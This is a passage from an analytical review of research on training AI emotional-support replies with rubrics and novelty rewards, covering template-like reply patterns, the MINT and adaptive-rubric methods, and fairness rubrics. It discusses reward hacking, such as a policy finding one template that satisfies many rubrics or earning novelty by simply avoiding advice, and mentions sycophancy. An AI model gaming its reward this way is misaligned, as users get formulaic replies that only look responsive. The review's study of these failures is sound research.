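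An adversary could look for templates by attacking many rubrics at once. It would write one template with blanks, fill it in for a hundred prompts, and grade each reply against its prompt's rubric. A high average score would show that a template can satisfy the rubrics, even if a judge found nothing wrong with any single reply. Yang and colleagues suggest sharing confirmed defects between similar prompts, but only to make their method more efficient. If done carelessly, this sharing could add the same criterion to all those rubrics and give the policy a new stock phrase to learn.

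## How formulaic are models' supportive replies, and can training vary them?

None of the rubric experiments labelled the tactics in a trained model's replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues labelled them in emotional-support replies from six existing models. They didn't train the models, so their study can show how formulaic the replies are but not what made them so.

### Ten tactics

The researchers drew a first list of tactics from psychological work on empathy and revised it as they read replies, ending with ten. The examples in the table are invented for the message about the missed funeral, and the letters are those used in the researchers' template.

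| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | "Many people feel guilty after missing a funeral." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "You wanted to be there, and the consulate refused your visa." |
| Empowerment | E | "You'll get through this." |
| Reappraisal | R | "It was out of your control." |
| Advice | A | "You could light a candle for him tonight." |
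| Information | I | "Some funeral homes record the service." |
| Questioning | – | "What was your father like?" |
| Self-disclosure | – | "I missed my grandmother's funeral too." |
| Assistance | – | "I'm here if you want to talk." |

The first of two studies used 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. The researchers hired 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field, who wrote 290 replies as if to a close friend. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered every post, with instructions to write an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter.

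Human raters then marked which words served which tactic. For example, in "I'm sorry that you missed the funeral", the first three words are an emotional expression and the rest is a paraphrase. Three raters labelled the same 100 replies and agreed fairly well on which tactics each sentence contained (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They agreed less on the order, and turning one rater's sequence into another's took 3.7 changes on average, in sequences of about 11 tactics.

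The second study used 1,000 other posts and newer models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3). For each post, the human reply was the top-voted Reddit comment of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the replies. On the first study's replies, its labels matched the human ones moderately well overall (F1 score 0.70, where 1 is perfect) but poorly for reappraisal (0.45).

In the first study, models and people both used about five different tactics per reply, but the models kept using the same ones. Across both studies, each model paraphrased in 95% to 100% of its replies and offered validation in 89% to 96%. In the first study, the models asked a question in at most 11% of replies and never disclosed anything about themselves. The hired writers disclosed something about themselves in 17% of their replies, and Reddit commenters did so in 68% of theirs.

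### A template written as a pattern

To study order, the researchers turned each reply into a string of letters, writing a tactic once if it occurred several times in a row. They then searched the first study's strings for a pattern that fitted many replies and covered most of each one. The result was:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

Square brackets mean any of the letters inside them. A plus sign means one or more letters from that set, in any order, and a question mark means at most one. The reply may start with an emotional expression. It then paraphrases or validates, may add sympathy or encouragement, and moves to advice, information or more paraphrasing, then alternates between comfort and practical help. A reply that ends early also fits if it matches the pattern up to the end of one of the last five blocks.

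The fill-in-the-blank reply to the funeral message fits from start to finish:

| Words | Tactic | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "It makes sense" | Validation | `[PV]+` |
| "to feel guilty about missing the funeral. The visa refusal kept you away," | Paraphrasing | `[AIP]+` |
| "and you didn't choose it." | Reappraisal | `[VXER]+` |
| "You could light a candle for him tonight." | Advice | `[AIP]+` |

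Its string is VPRA, and the reply about the missed wedding has the same string. Reply A, the stock condolence, does not fit because it goes straight from validation to an offer of help. A reply that opened by asking what the father was like would not fit either.

The next table shows the percentage of replies that fit the pattern's opening (its first four parts) and the percentage that fit the whole pattern. The last column shows how much of a matching reply the whole pattern covers.

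| Writer | Fits the opening | Fits the whole pattern | Share of reply covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired writers | 61.0 | 40.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7 | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 71.9 | 68.9 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9 | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 81.1 |

One template fits 83% to 90% of model replies in the first study and 60% to 83% in the second, whose data weren't used to design it. In the replies that fit, the template covers 81% to 92% of the reply.

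However, the pattern is looser than the word "template" suggests. After the opening, it alternates between two sets of tactics, AIP and VXER, so it allows those seven tactics in any order. A reply that fits the opening can fail the rest only by asking a question, offering help or disclosing something personal before the pattern is complete. The best evidence of a shared order is therefore the opening, where the gap between models and people is still large, especially in the second study. The rest of the pattern mainly shows that models use a limited set of tactics, which is partly sensible because a model has no personal experiences to disclose.

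The comparison is also between single models and groups of people. Each hired writer may have had a personal template, and 27 different templates would look like variety. But millions of users get replies from the same few models, while a person who asks several friends for support hears from people with different habits.

Paraphrasing is the most important tactic for judging finer rubrics, because it puts the user's details into the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues stress that the replies often refer back to what the user said, unlike an automated voicemail message. A criterion that requires a reply to mention the visa refusal would reward something these models already do in nearly every reply. Models that people actually use therefore already write the kind of reply that can earn full marks on a prompt-specific rubric while following a fixed template.

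The study doesn't connect the template to rubric training. The rule-based rewards in OpenAI's safety training may have shaped two of the six models, but the template is about as common in models from other developers. The researchers think the models learned it from human writing. The hired writers' 40% match is consistent with this, although the researchers can't rule out that a few of the writers used AI.

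### Is a template that people like a fault?

In the first study, 500 other people rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The hired writers averaged 3.71 and the three models between 4.14 and 4.20. Ratings of appropriateness followed the same pattern. Length doesn't explain the difference, because Llama's and Qwen's replies were much shorter than the hired writers'. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI-written replies, and they suggest that the template is one reason. They don't report whether replies that fit the template earned higher ratings than the same model's other replies, so this remains a conjecture.

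The template may also be good practice, since a bereaved user gains nothing if the model puts advice before sympathy just for variety. The researchers say their description of the template is not a value judgement.

The ratings reflect first impressions, though. Each rater read four to eight replies, including at least one by a person, and each reply answered someone else's post. The researchers expect the cadence to become noticeable only after several interactions. They also argue that a model that responds the same way to every kind of problem must be ignoring some features of the situation. If it validates everyone, it will validate users who are mistaken. The researchers link this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, but they didn't test the link.

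*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark of longer conversations in which people and 16 models continued the same 300 emotional-support dialogues. The models used a narrower range of support strategies than people did, chiefly reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. Human judges still preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied.

In 20 of the dialogues, the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or unwilling to accept help. Models that had beaten the average person only matched that average in these dialogues. People more often openly acknowledged the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. Twenty dialogues are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model came second in the benchmark. But the result suggests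 that a well-liked template might fail with a user who has already rejected it.

### The same tactics in the next turn

A template works less well across a conversation than in a single exchange because the user's needs can change. The bereaved user may first want comfort, then want to talk about their father, and only later want practical suggestions. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with empathy rubrics that stay fixed throughout a dialogue.

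*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how much supporters vary their tactics by calculating "stickiness", the probability that a tactic used in one turn recurs in the supporter's next turn. It used the same ten tactics, with a small model trained to detect each one. The replies came from 322 real conversations where people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, and from 50 conversations with human supporters.

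The probability that a tactic recurred was 0.50 to 0.56 for the models and 0.27 for people. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, was nearly the same for both groups, but the models' replies were more repetitive on measures of shared wording.

Recurrence depends heavily on how many tactics a reply uses. A supporter who used five of the ten tactics at random in every turn would repeat half of them by chance, while one who used two would repeat a fifth. The human supporters wrote about 21 words and used two tactics per turn, so much of the gap may come from the models' longer replies. Zhan and colleagues also calculated how often a tactic appears when the previous turn did not use it. Models were much more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it, whereas the previous turn made little difference for people, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

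There is some evidence that users mind. In the 69 conversations that users rated, those whose conversations had more recurrence were less willing to use the system again (a correlation of −0.287, with p = 0.017). Recurrence also correlated negatively with the other three ratings, such as how engaged users felt, but only the first result was significant. Since it was the only significant one among eight correlations, it could easily be a chance finding.

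### Rewarding a change of tactics

Zhan and colleagues then trained models to repeat themselves less. Their method, MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training), uses GRPO with eight candidate replies per turn. The reward combines a novelty term with a quality score from PsychoCounsel, a reward model trained on more than 36,000 preferences between counselling replies. Some versions also add a term for breadth.

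Novelty compares the tactics in the new reply with those in the supporter's previous turn:

$$D = \sum_k Q_k \log\frac{Q_k}{P_k}$$

Here $Q_k$ is tactic $k$'s share of all the tactic labels in the new reply, and $P_k$ is its share in the previous turn. The method adds 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero, and caps $D$ at 5. Breadth is the entropy of the new reply's tactics, which is higher when the reply spreads its sentences over more of them:

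$$H = -\sum_k Q_k \log Q_k$$

Suppose the previous reply to the bereaved user contained one validation and one piece of advice. With 0.1 added for each of the ten tactics, the total count is 3. Each tactic that the reply used has a share of 1.1/3 = 0.367, and each of the others has 0.1/3 = 0.033. Four possible next replies would score as follows, if each uses its tactics once:

| Tactics in the next reply | Novelty | Breadth |
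|---|---|---|
| Validation, advice | 0 | 1.64 |
| Validation, question | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Paraphrase, question | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Validation, advice, paraphrase, question | 0.54 | 1.80 |

The third reply scores higher on the novelty term because it drops both old tactics, while the fourth scores higher on the breadth term because it repeats them and adds two more.

Zhan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on 315 turns from the 50 conversations with human supporters. GPT-OSS-120B rated the empathy of each reply from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the 1.7B model's result, then the 4B model's.

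| Method | Empathy | Tactics per reply | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 3.60 / 3.75 | 4.5 / 4.7 | 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Untrained, prompt lists tactics already used | 3.89 / 3.78 | 3.6 / 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Quality reward alone | 4.42 / 4.62 | 6.4 / 6.6 | 0.65 / 0.67 |
| Quality plus varied word choice | 4.38 / 4.58 | 5.9 / 5.6 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Quality plus novelty | 4.54 / 4.67 | 5.0 / 4.7 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
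| Quality plus breadth | 3.56 / 3.49 | 8.6 / 8.8 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Quality plus novelty and breadth | 4.25 / 4.08 | 6.8 / 7.7 | 0.64 / 0.72 |

Training on quality alone made the models repeat their predecessor's tactics more. PsychoCounsel learned from preferences based on seven general principles of counselling, so this result is relevant to general criteria even though the reward wasn't a rubric. But the replies also grew from about 70 words to 200, and each used two more tactics, which by itself increases repetition.

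A bonus for spreading probability over more possible next words reduced recurrence on the 4B model compared with quality training alone, but recurrence did not fall below the untrained model's level at either size. A model can get this bonus by varying its phrasing while it keeps validating and advising.

Rewarding quality plus novelty gave the best balance. Compared with the untrained models, it raised empathy by an average of 25.3% and reduced recurrence on the 4B model by 26.3%. The trained and untrained 4B models used the same number of tactics per reply, so the drop in recurrence doesn't come from using fewer tactics. Most of the empathy gain comes from the quality reward, which raised empathy by about 23% without the novelty term.

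According to the paper's abstract, MINT beat every alternative on both measures, but the results don't support this. On the 1.7B model, MINT left recurrence unchanged. Telling the untrained model which tactics the supporter had already used, and asking it to prefer others, lowered recurrence to 0.40 at both sizes, slightly below MINT's result on the 4B model. The better argument for training is that MINT's replies scored much higher for empathy than the replies from that prompt.

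Rewarding breadth backfired, as the small calculation would suggest. The models put nearly nine tactics into each reply and talked much more about themselves. Using several tactics in one reply can still be useful. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) found that letting an eight-billion-parameter model combine strategies made it more likely to resolve the user's problem within ten turns. Reinforcement learning combined with a reasoning step increased that likelihood further. The two results don't contradict each other, because resolving a problem is a different goal from avoiding repetition.

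### Can novelty become a habit?

The novelty term compares each reply only with the previous one. A policy that alternated between validation with advice and paraphrasing with a question would earn a novelty score of 1.60 every time, though the user would soon notice that every second reply was the same.

In training, a policy could earn the novelty reward through an even simpler habit, avoiding advice, without keeping track of the conversation. This could work because the previous turns in training came from real chatbots, which gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns. The results are compatible with this. On the five-point scale for unsolicited advice, the 4B model's score fell from 2.01 before training to 1.73 with the quality reward alone and 1.11 with novelty added. Avoiding advice may well be an improvement for most users, but it would be a new fixed rule.

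The test couldn't show whether the model alternates tactics across its own replies, because a person had written all the earlier supporter turns in each conversation. Recurrence therefore measured whether the model repeated that person's tactics rather than its own. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether MINT stays varied over a whole conversation of its own. They didn't run live tests because participants would have had to share distressing experiences with an untested system.

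The empathy score may encourage a formula too. The judge rates each reply on six general questions, such as how far it validates emotions, encourages the user to say more and avoids unsolicited advice. Its instructions include examples of good replies, most of which validate first and then ask an open question. In one test conversation, the human supporter offered to come over, sit on the couch and watch television with the user. That reply scored 2.83, while the 4B MINT model's reply scored the maximum of 5.00. The tactic detector found no tactic in the human reply, although an offer to come over is plainly assistance. If the detector often misses such informal offers, it understates how much people repeat themselves.

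The paper prints MINT's replies to three users: one burnt out after a promotion, one considering therapy for the first time, and one out of work. The 4B model begins all three replies with "It sounds like you're". Each reply credits the user with something they have "already" done or shown and ends by asking about a small next step. When trained on quality alone, the same model opens all three with "It sounds like you're carrying a lot". Before training, it opened them in three different ways.

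Three examples can't show how common these habits are, and the first two users open with the same sentence. But the examples show what relocation would look like, since each reply differs in tactics from the human turn before it but resembles the other two replies. Recurrence between turns can't detect this resemblance because it doesn't compare different users' conversations.

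## Do rubrics fitted to each turn make empathy less formulaic?

MINT rewards a reply for using different tactics from the previous turn, whether or not the user needs a change. A rubric written for each turn could reward a change only when the user's situation calls for one. Earlier empathy rubrics stayed the same from turn to turn. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* trains models on rubrics written for each turn and is the closest existing test of whether finer criteria make empathy less formulaic.

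### Five criteria for every reply

*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui et al., 2025) used a fixed rubric. The training data came from about 22,000 conversations written by GPT-4o, each combining an emotional situation with one of 671 real profiles from a personality-type forum. The model first learned to imitate the easier conversations, then trained on the harder ones with GRPO, writing eight replies to each message.

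Every reply had four marked parts in a set order: what the user means, reasoning about it, a label for the user's emotion, and the response. A third of the reward depended on following this format, a third on labelling the emotion correctly, and a third on a judge's rating of the response for relevance, fluency, empathy, persona consistency and safety.

This last stage, reinforcement learning, added little to the empathy the model had learned by imitation. GPT-5-mini's rating of Qwen2.5-7B's empathy rose from 2.59 to 3.74 with imitation alone and to 3.79 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved persona consistency more than empathy, from 4.39 to 4.64. GPT-5-mini rated the replies on the same five criteria as the training judge.

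Three psychology experts also compared replies in 160 test cases, with a language model deciding when they couldn't agree after discussion. They preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to PsyLLM, a specialized counselling model, particularly on empathy and relevance. But they didn't compare it with the model trained by imitation alone, so their preference doesn't show that the rubric helped.

In one published example, a user who had refused the advances of a friend's boyfriend asks whether the model has ever had a friend who ignored its boundaries. Kardia-R1 replies: "Absolutely—respect builds trust. Holding your ground in those moments really protects what matters." The reply doesn't answer the question and would suit almost anyone who had set a boundary. GPT-4o and another empathy system also open with "Absolutely" and a general remark about boundaries. Yuan and colleagues present Kardia-R1's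 reply as the one that best fits this user's personality.

### A new rubric at every turn

Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution, the method in *Evolving Support Priorities*, keeps three dimensions of empathy fixed and rewrites the criteria and weights under them at every turn. The dimensions come from Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, a benchmark of supportive conversations:

- Cognitive empathy is understanding what troubles the user and, where useful, helping them see it differently.
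- Affective empathy is recognizing and accepting what the user feels. The definition explicitly excludes exaggerated or formulaic displays.
- Proactive empathy is strengthening the user's ability to act, which takes more than advice or general encouragement.

Before each reply, a generator built on Qwen3-8B reads the conversation so far. It gives each dimension $d$ a weight $w_d$, with the weights adding up to 1, and writes a set of criteria $C_d$ for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then gives each candidate reply a score $s_{d,i}$ between 0 and 1 on every criterion. The reward is the weighted sum of the dimensions' average scores:

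$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\frac{1}{|C_d|}\sum_i s_{d,i}$$

The policy writes six replies at each turn, and all six face the same rubric. The user's next message brings a new one.

The researchers used this reward in place of the original one in two existing systems. In *RLVER* (2025), the reward comes from the emotion scores of a simulated user. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, record the user's unmet needs as three numbers, one for each dimension of empathy. A reply earns as much as it reduces the distance to zero:

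$$r_t = \sqrt{x_{t-1}^2+y_{t-1}^2+z_{t-1}^2}-\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}$$

*Evolving Support Priorities* describes the rewards in such systems as largely fixed across turns, but MICA's formula already prioritizes different needs as the user's needs change. Suppose the bereaved user starts with a cognitive need of 3, an affective need of 6 and a proactive need of 2. Reducing the affective need by 1 earns 0.84, while reducing the proactive need by 1 earns 0.22. Once the affective need has fallen to 1, the same reductions earn 0.14 and 0.43. A comparison with MICA therefore doesn't isolate the effect of letting priorities change, and it also tests the new criteria and the human preferences behind them.

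### The funeral message with two sets of weights

The message about the missed funeral calls for affective empathy if it ends with "I keep thinking I let him down" and proactive empathy if it ends with "What can I do for him from here?" The paper gives weights for two comparable cases. For a parent who blames themselves for a son's withdrawal, the weights are 0.30 cognitive, 0.45 affective and 0.25 proactive. For a user with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, they are 0.30 cognitive, 0.25 affective and 0.45 proactive.

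The table applies these weights to three replies. Reply B, from earlier, names the guilt and refers back to the consulate turning the user away. Reply D gives practical advice: "Ask whether anyone recorded the service. You could watch it with a friend on Sunday and say a few words." The third is the fill-in-the-blank reply about the guilt, the visa refusal and the candle. The scores out of 5 are invented, and each reply keeps the same scores for both endings so that any difference comes from the weights.

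| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Equal weights | "I let him down" | "What can I do?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Reply D | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Fill-in-the-blank reply | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, Reply B scores higher than Reply D however the message ends. Changing the weights to suit the message makes the practical reply score higher when the user asks for practical help, as the method is meant to ensure.

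The fill-in-the-blank reply scores 0.80 under any weighting, because it scores 0.80 on all three dimensions and the weights add up to 1. A policy that offers some understanding, some comfort and a suggestion in every turn therefore keeps its score when the priorities change. Only new criteria could lower it, for instance by requiring a suggestion that the user's relatives abroad could join in.

### How the generator learned its priorities

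The generator trained in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate about 1,500 rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written for turns in existing support conversations. For each turn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the original reply and labels for the reply's tactics. Two other models checked that each rubric was clear and specific to its turn.

The paper prints two of these rubrics, one for a user who feels awkward about contacting a silent friend and one for a manager whose team member won't adopt a new process. Both weight cognitive empathy at 0.40, affective empathy at 0.25 and proactive empathy at 0.35. The first includes items titled "Validate the Feeling of Awkwardness" and "Provide Actionable Conversational Tools", and the second includes "Validate the Seeker's Compounded Challenge" and "Offer Actionable Conversation Tactics". The longer descriptions under these titles refer to each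 user's situation, but the titles look like they come from a single template, and a policy could satisfy both rubrics with the same sequence of tactics.

The second stage used about 2,800 human preferences. The researchers took conversations with human users, stopped them partway through, and had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each write the next reply. Three annotators compared each pair of replies, and the majority decided. The generator received a reward when its rubric scored the preferred reply higher. It received a smaller reward when the ranking of the rubric's weights matched the tactics in the preferred reply, such as a high affective weight for a reply that mostly validated feelings.

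After the first stage, cognitive empathy had the largest weight at almost every turn and for almost every emotion. After the second, affective empathy had the largest weight early in a conversation, until cognitive empathy overtook it around turn 8. The weights also varied more with the user's emotion, and negative emotions shifted them towards affective empathy.

The average pattern resembles a template for a whole conversation, with comfort first and analysis later. Training may have covered mainly the first half of this template, since its conversations lasted eight turns.

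The researchers tested the generator on 166 pairs of replies that it hadn't seen. Under its rubrics, the reply that people preferred scored higher in 59.4% of pairs and lower in 29.1%. Before training, the figures were 49.3% and 36.8%.

### Three judges agree on the winner but not the margin

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with each system and tested it on three benchmarks. SentientBench uses the same kind of simulated user as RLVER's training and measures how the user's emotions develop during a conversation. EQBench3 combines role-play with transcript analysis. EMPA tracks the user's needs on the three dimensions, and its score combines the final outcome with how efficiently and steadily the model reached it. In the table, "adaptive" means Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution supplied the reward.

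| Benchmark | Judge | Untrained | RLVER | MICA | Adaptive RLVER | Adaptive MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 | 87.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 | 94.8 |
| EQBench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
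| | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 | 36.7 |

The adaptive versions took the first two places in every row. The largest gain was on EMPA under Gemini-2.5-Pro, where an adaptive version scored 83.54, compared with 28.11 for MICA, the strongest baseline. Under GPT-5.5, the gain on the same benchmark was only 13 points, from 25.42 to 38.44.

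GPT-5.5 gave the untrained model a higher EMPA score than the other two judges did, so it isn't simply stricter. Its scores for the untrained and trained models differed much less than theirs. Training may have instilled habits that raise scores from DeepSeek and Gemini but mostly not from GPT-5.5. The difference could also come from EMPA's design. The judge's verdicts influence how the simulated user behaves and when the conversation ends, so a different judge can change the conversation as well as the score. Either way, an increase from 28 to 84 doesn't mean that the replies became three times as empathetic.

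The judges aren't fully independent of the training either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the highest EMPA scores, also wrote the first set of rubrics, and a smaller model from the same family scored replies during training. All three judges come from model families that also wrote the replies in the preference data.

The 28.11 for MICA may also be too low. It comes from a reproduction of MICA, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported 58.2 with the same starting model. The two papers' scores for the untrained model are close (15.7 and 15.95 under Gemini), so their scales seem comparable. Measured against the published result, the gain over MICA would be 25 points instead of 55.

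EMPA scores also depend heavily on the training method. In MICA's original experiments, ordinary GRPO scored 28.2. The full method used the same measure of progress at each turn but assigned credit to turns differently, and it scored 58.2. The same change added only about one point on EQ-Bench, another test of emotional intelligence.

### Changing weights or changing criteria?

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time from the adaptive version of RLVER. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results on SentientBench.

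| Reward | Score | Successful conversations (%) | Failed conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICA's reward model | 22.9 | 1.3 | 65.0 |
| Generator without preference training | 28.2 | 10.7 | 62.0 |
| Six fixed criteria, changing weights | 41.6 | 1.3 | 41.3 |
| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.2 | 34.3 | 24.0 |
| Full method | 91.4 | 72.3 | 2.0 |

Fixing the criteria lowered the score by 50 points, and fixing the weights lowered it by 27. Changing the criteria each turn seems to matter more than changing the weights, which fits the funeral example, where new weights alone weren't enough to get rid of the template. But the two losses can't be added, because the effect of each part may depend on the other. Some of the 50-point loss may also have come from the fixed criteria being less detailed than the generated ones. In the generator's training data, rubrics averaged nearly eight criteria,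 each with about 100 words describing what earns every mark from 0 to 5.

The experiment lacks the most useful comparison, a run in the same system with an ordinary rubric whose weights and criteria are both fixed. Kardia-R1, which was trained with a fixed rubric, is a partial substitute. It scored below the untrained model on EQBench3 and EMPA under all three judges, and above it on SentientBench. But it was also trained on different data, with personality profiles and a required format, so the fixed rubric may not be the reason for these scores.

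Writing new criteria for each turn was not enough by itself. The generator without preference training did this too, but the policy trained on its criteria scored 28.2, while RLVER scored 46.5 with no rubric. Much of the method's success seems to depend on learning from people which criteria separate better replies from worse ones.

### Did the replies become less formulaic?

*Evolving Support Priorities* uses MINT's tactic detector to measure how often each tactic occurs in replies from the EMPA conversations. MICA relied mainly on paraphrasing. With adaptive rubrics, it asked more questions and offered more reappraisal, information and encouragement. RLVER moved away from paraphrasing and advice towards reappraisal. The paper doesn't count repeated phrases or layouts, or compare the order of tactics in different replies.

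These are real changes in behaviour, but a policy could also broaden its mix of tactics by alternating them regardless of the user's needs, or by putting more of them into every reply, as happened when MINT rewarded breadth.

The breakdown by emotion is better evidence. MICA used much the same tactics whatever the user felt, whereas the adaptive versions varied them more from one emotion to another. This suggests that the variety depends partly on the user. But the analysis sorts users into only six basic emotions, so a policy with one fixed sequence of tactics for each emotion could produce the same result.

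Scores on the EMPA benchmark can't settle whether rubrics fitted to each turn make empathy less formulaic. To check that EMPA penalizes empty comfort, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues replaced 98 replies with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of cases. In another test, they kept 251 replies unchanged but reversed some of what the simulated user wanted. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, but the median drop was only 0.17, compared with 4.68 for the platitudes. EMPA therefore catches most hollow replies but is less sensitive to whether a decent reply suits the particular user. It can also penalize soothing that repeats within a conversation, but it can't detect when different users receive the same reply.

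Two component scores from EQBench3 offer indirect evidence. All three judges rated the adaptive versions more humanlike than RLVER and MICA, but less warm. Gemini-2.5-Pro, for example, gave adaptive RLVER 10.9 for humanlike interaction and 7.2 for warmth, compared with 9.0 and 9.3 for MICA. The policy may have dropped some of the effusive comfort that makes chatbots sound alike, or it may just have become colder. In larger Qwen3 models, warmth rose along with the other scores compared with the untrained versions, so the loss of warmth isn't inevitable.

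People also preferred adaptive RLVER's replies. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 conversations from a pool of 50 and chose among three anonymous next replies. Leaving out ties, they chose adaptive RLVER 51.5% of the time, ordinary RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. This supports the judges' choice of winner, but not the large gap they saw between the two baselines. MICA beat RLVER by 17 to 33 points on SentientBench, while people chose the two about equally often. The annotators judged single replies, not whole conversations, and nobody asked them whether one system's replies sounded alike.

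In both printed preference pairs, the preferred and rejected replies all agree with the user, give some information and ask a question. This training would be unlikely to remove that habit, because both replies in each pair share it. One user wants to buy a game online, and the other thinks a friend needs a therapist. The preferred replies open with "Exactly" and "Your judgment is right" and end with a question. Two pairs out of 2,800 can't show how common the pattern is.

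## What happens on questions of fairness?

At least one experiment on empathy has used rubrics written for each turn, but no published study appears to have trained a model on prompt-specific rubrics for questions about bias, equal treatment or political balance and then measured how formulaic its answers were. The closest is *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), which used general criteria. The other evidence is indirect and comes from tests of existing models.

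### What a stock answer looks like

A stock answer to a question of fairness sounds considerate but makes no judgement. It may use a phrase such as "there are many perspectives on this", or give each side a paragraph of equal length even when the evidence is lopsided, as it is on whether vaccines cause autism. It may also replace the judgement with a disclaimer, such as telling a manager who asks about a dress code to consult a professional. These responses become formulaic when the model uses them regardless of the question, but any of them can be reasonable. For example, many people who ask a chatbot about abortion want to hear both sides.

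Fairness can require treating people alike or differently, as two messages adapted from a test question in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) show. An American shop owner writes: "My shop bans headwear. A Muslim assistant and a Christian assistant both want to wear baseball caps. Do I give them the same answer?" A second American owner sends the same message, except that the Muslim assistant wants to wear a hijab. The first owner should treat the two assistants alike, but the second shouldn't, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

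Suppose the general rubric has three criteria: the reply recognizes different perspectives (weight 2), uses respectful language (1) and treats both employees equally (3). The specific rubric for the caps requires the same answer for both (3) and the explanation that religion makes no difference here (2). The one for the hijab requires different answers (3) and the hijab's religious purpose as the reason (2). A policy could send both owners one of these replies:

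- **Stock:** "There are many perspectives on dress codes, and both employees deserve fair treatment. Consider consulting an HR professional."
- **Same answer:** "Yes. An employee's religion shouldn't change how you apply your rules."
- **Different answers:** "No. You have to accommodate the Muslim employee's religious practice if you reasonably can, so you can refuse only the other request."

| Reply | Caps, general | Caps, specific | Hijab, general | Hijab, specific |
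|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Same answer | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Different answers | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Under the general rubric, the reply that helps neither owner gets full marks, and the correct reply gets the lowest score on the hijab prompt. Under the specific rubrics, no single reply does well on both prompts.

Specific criteria may therefore work better here than they do for empathy. A policy can meet a criterion about guilt by copying the word "guilt" from the message into a template. Both shop owners mention religion and headwear, so the policy has to work out whether those details matter, not just copy them. It could still present every verdict in the same three sentences.

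The paired prompts that Fan and Yoon use in training would suit such cases. They put the replies to both versions into one GRPO group and score each reply on its own prompt's rubric. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to each shop owner and all 16 give the "same answer" reply. With a separate group for each prompt, the policy would learn nothing because the rewards within each group would be equal. In the combined group, the replies about the caps score 1 and those about the hijab score 0, so their advantages are +0.97 and −0.97. Training would therefore make the reply more likely for the caps, where it is right, and less likely for the hijab. The policy would still have to produce the right answer about the hijab by chance. Applying the method to fairness is only a suggestion.

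### Training on a general standard of equal treatment

Gaebler and colleagues started from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 criteria, of which the experiments used 89. Each of three open models, with 12 to 20 billion parameters, scored a pool of candidate replies on the criteria and also ranked them. The researchers fitted weights that predicted the rankings, then trained each model to imitate the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt.

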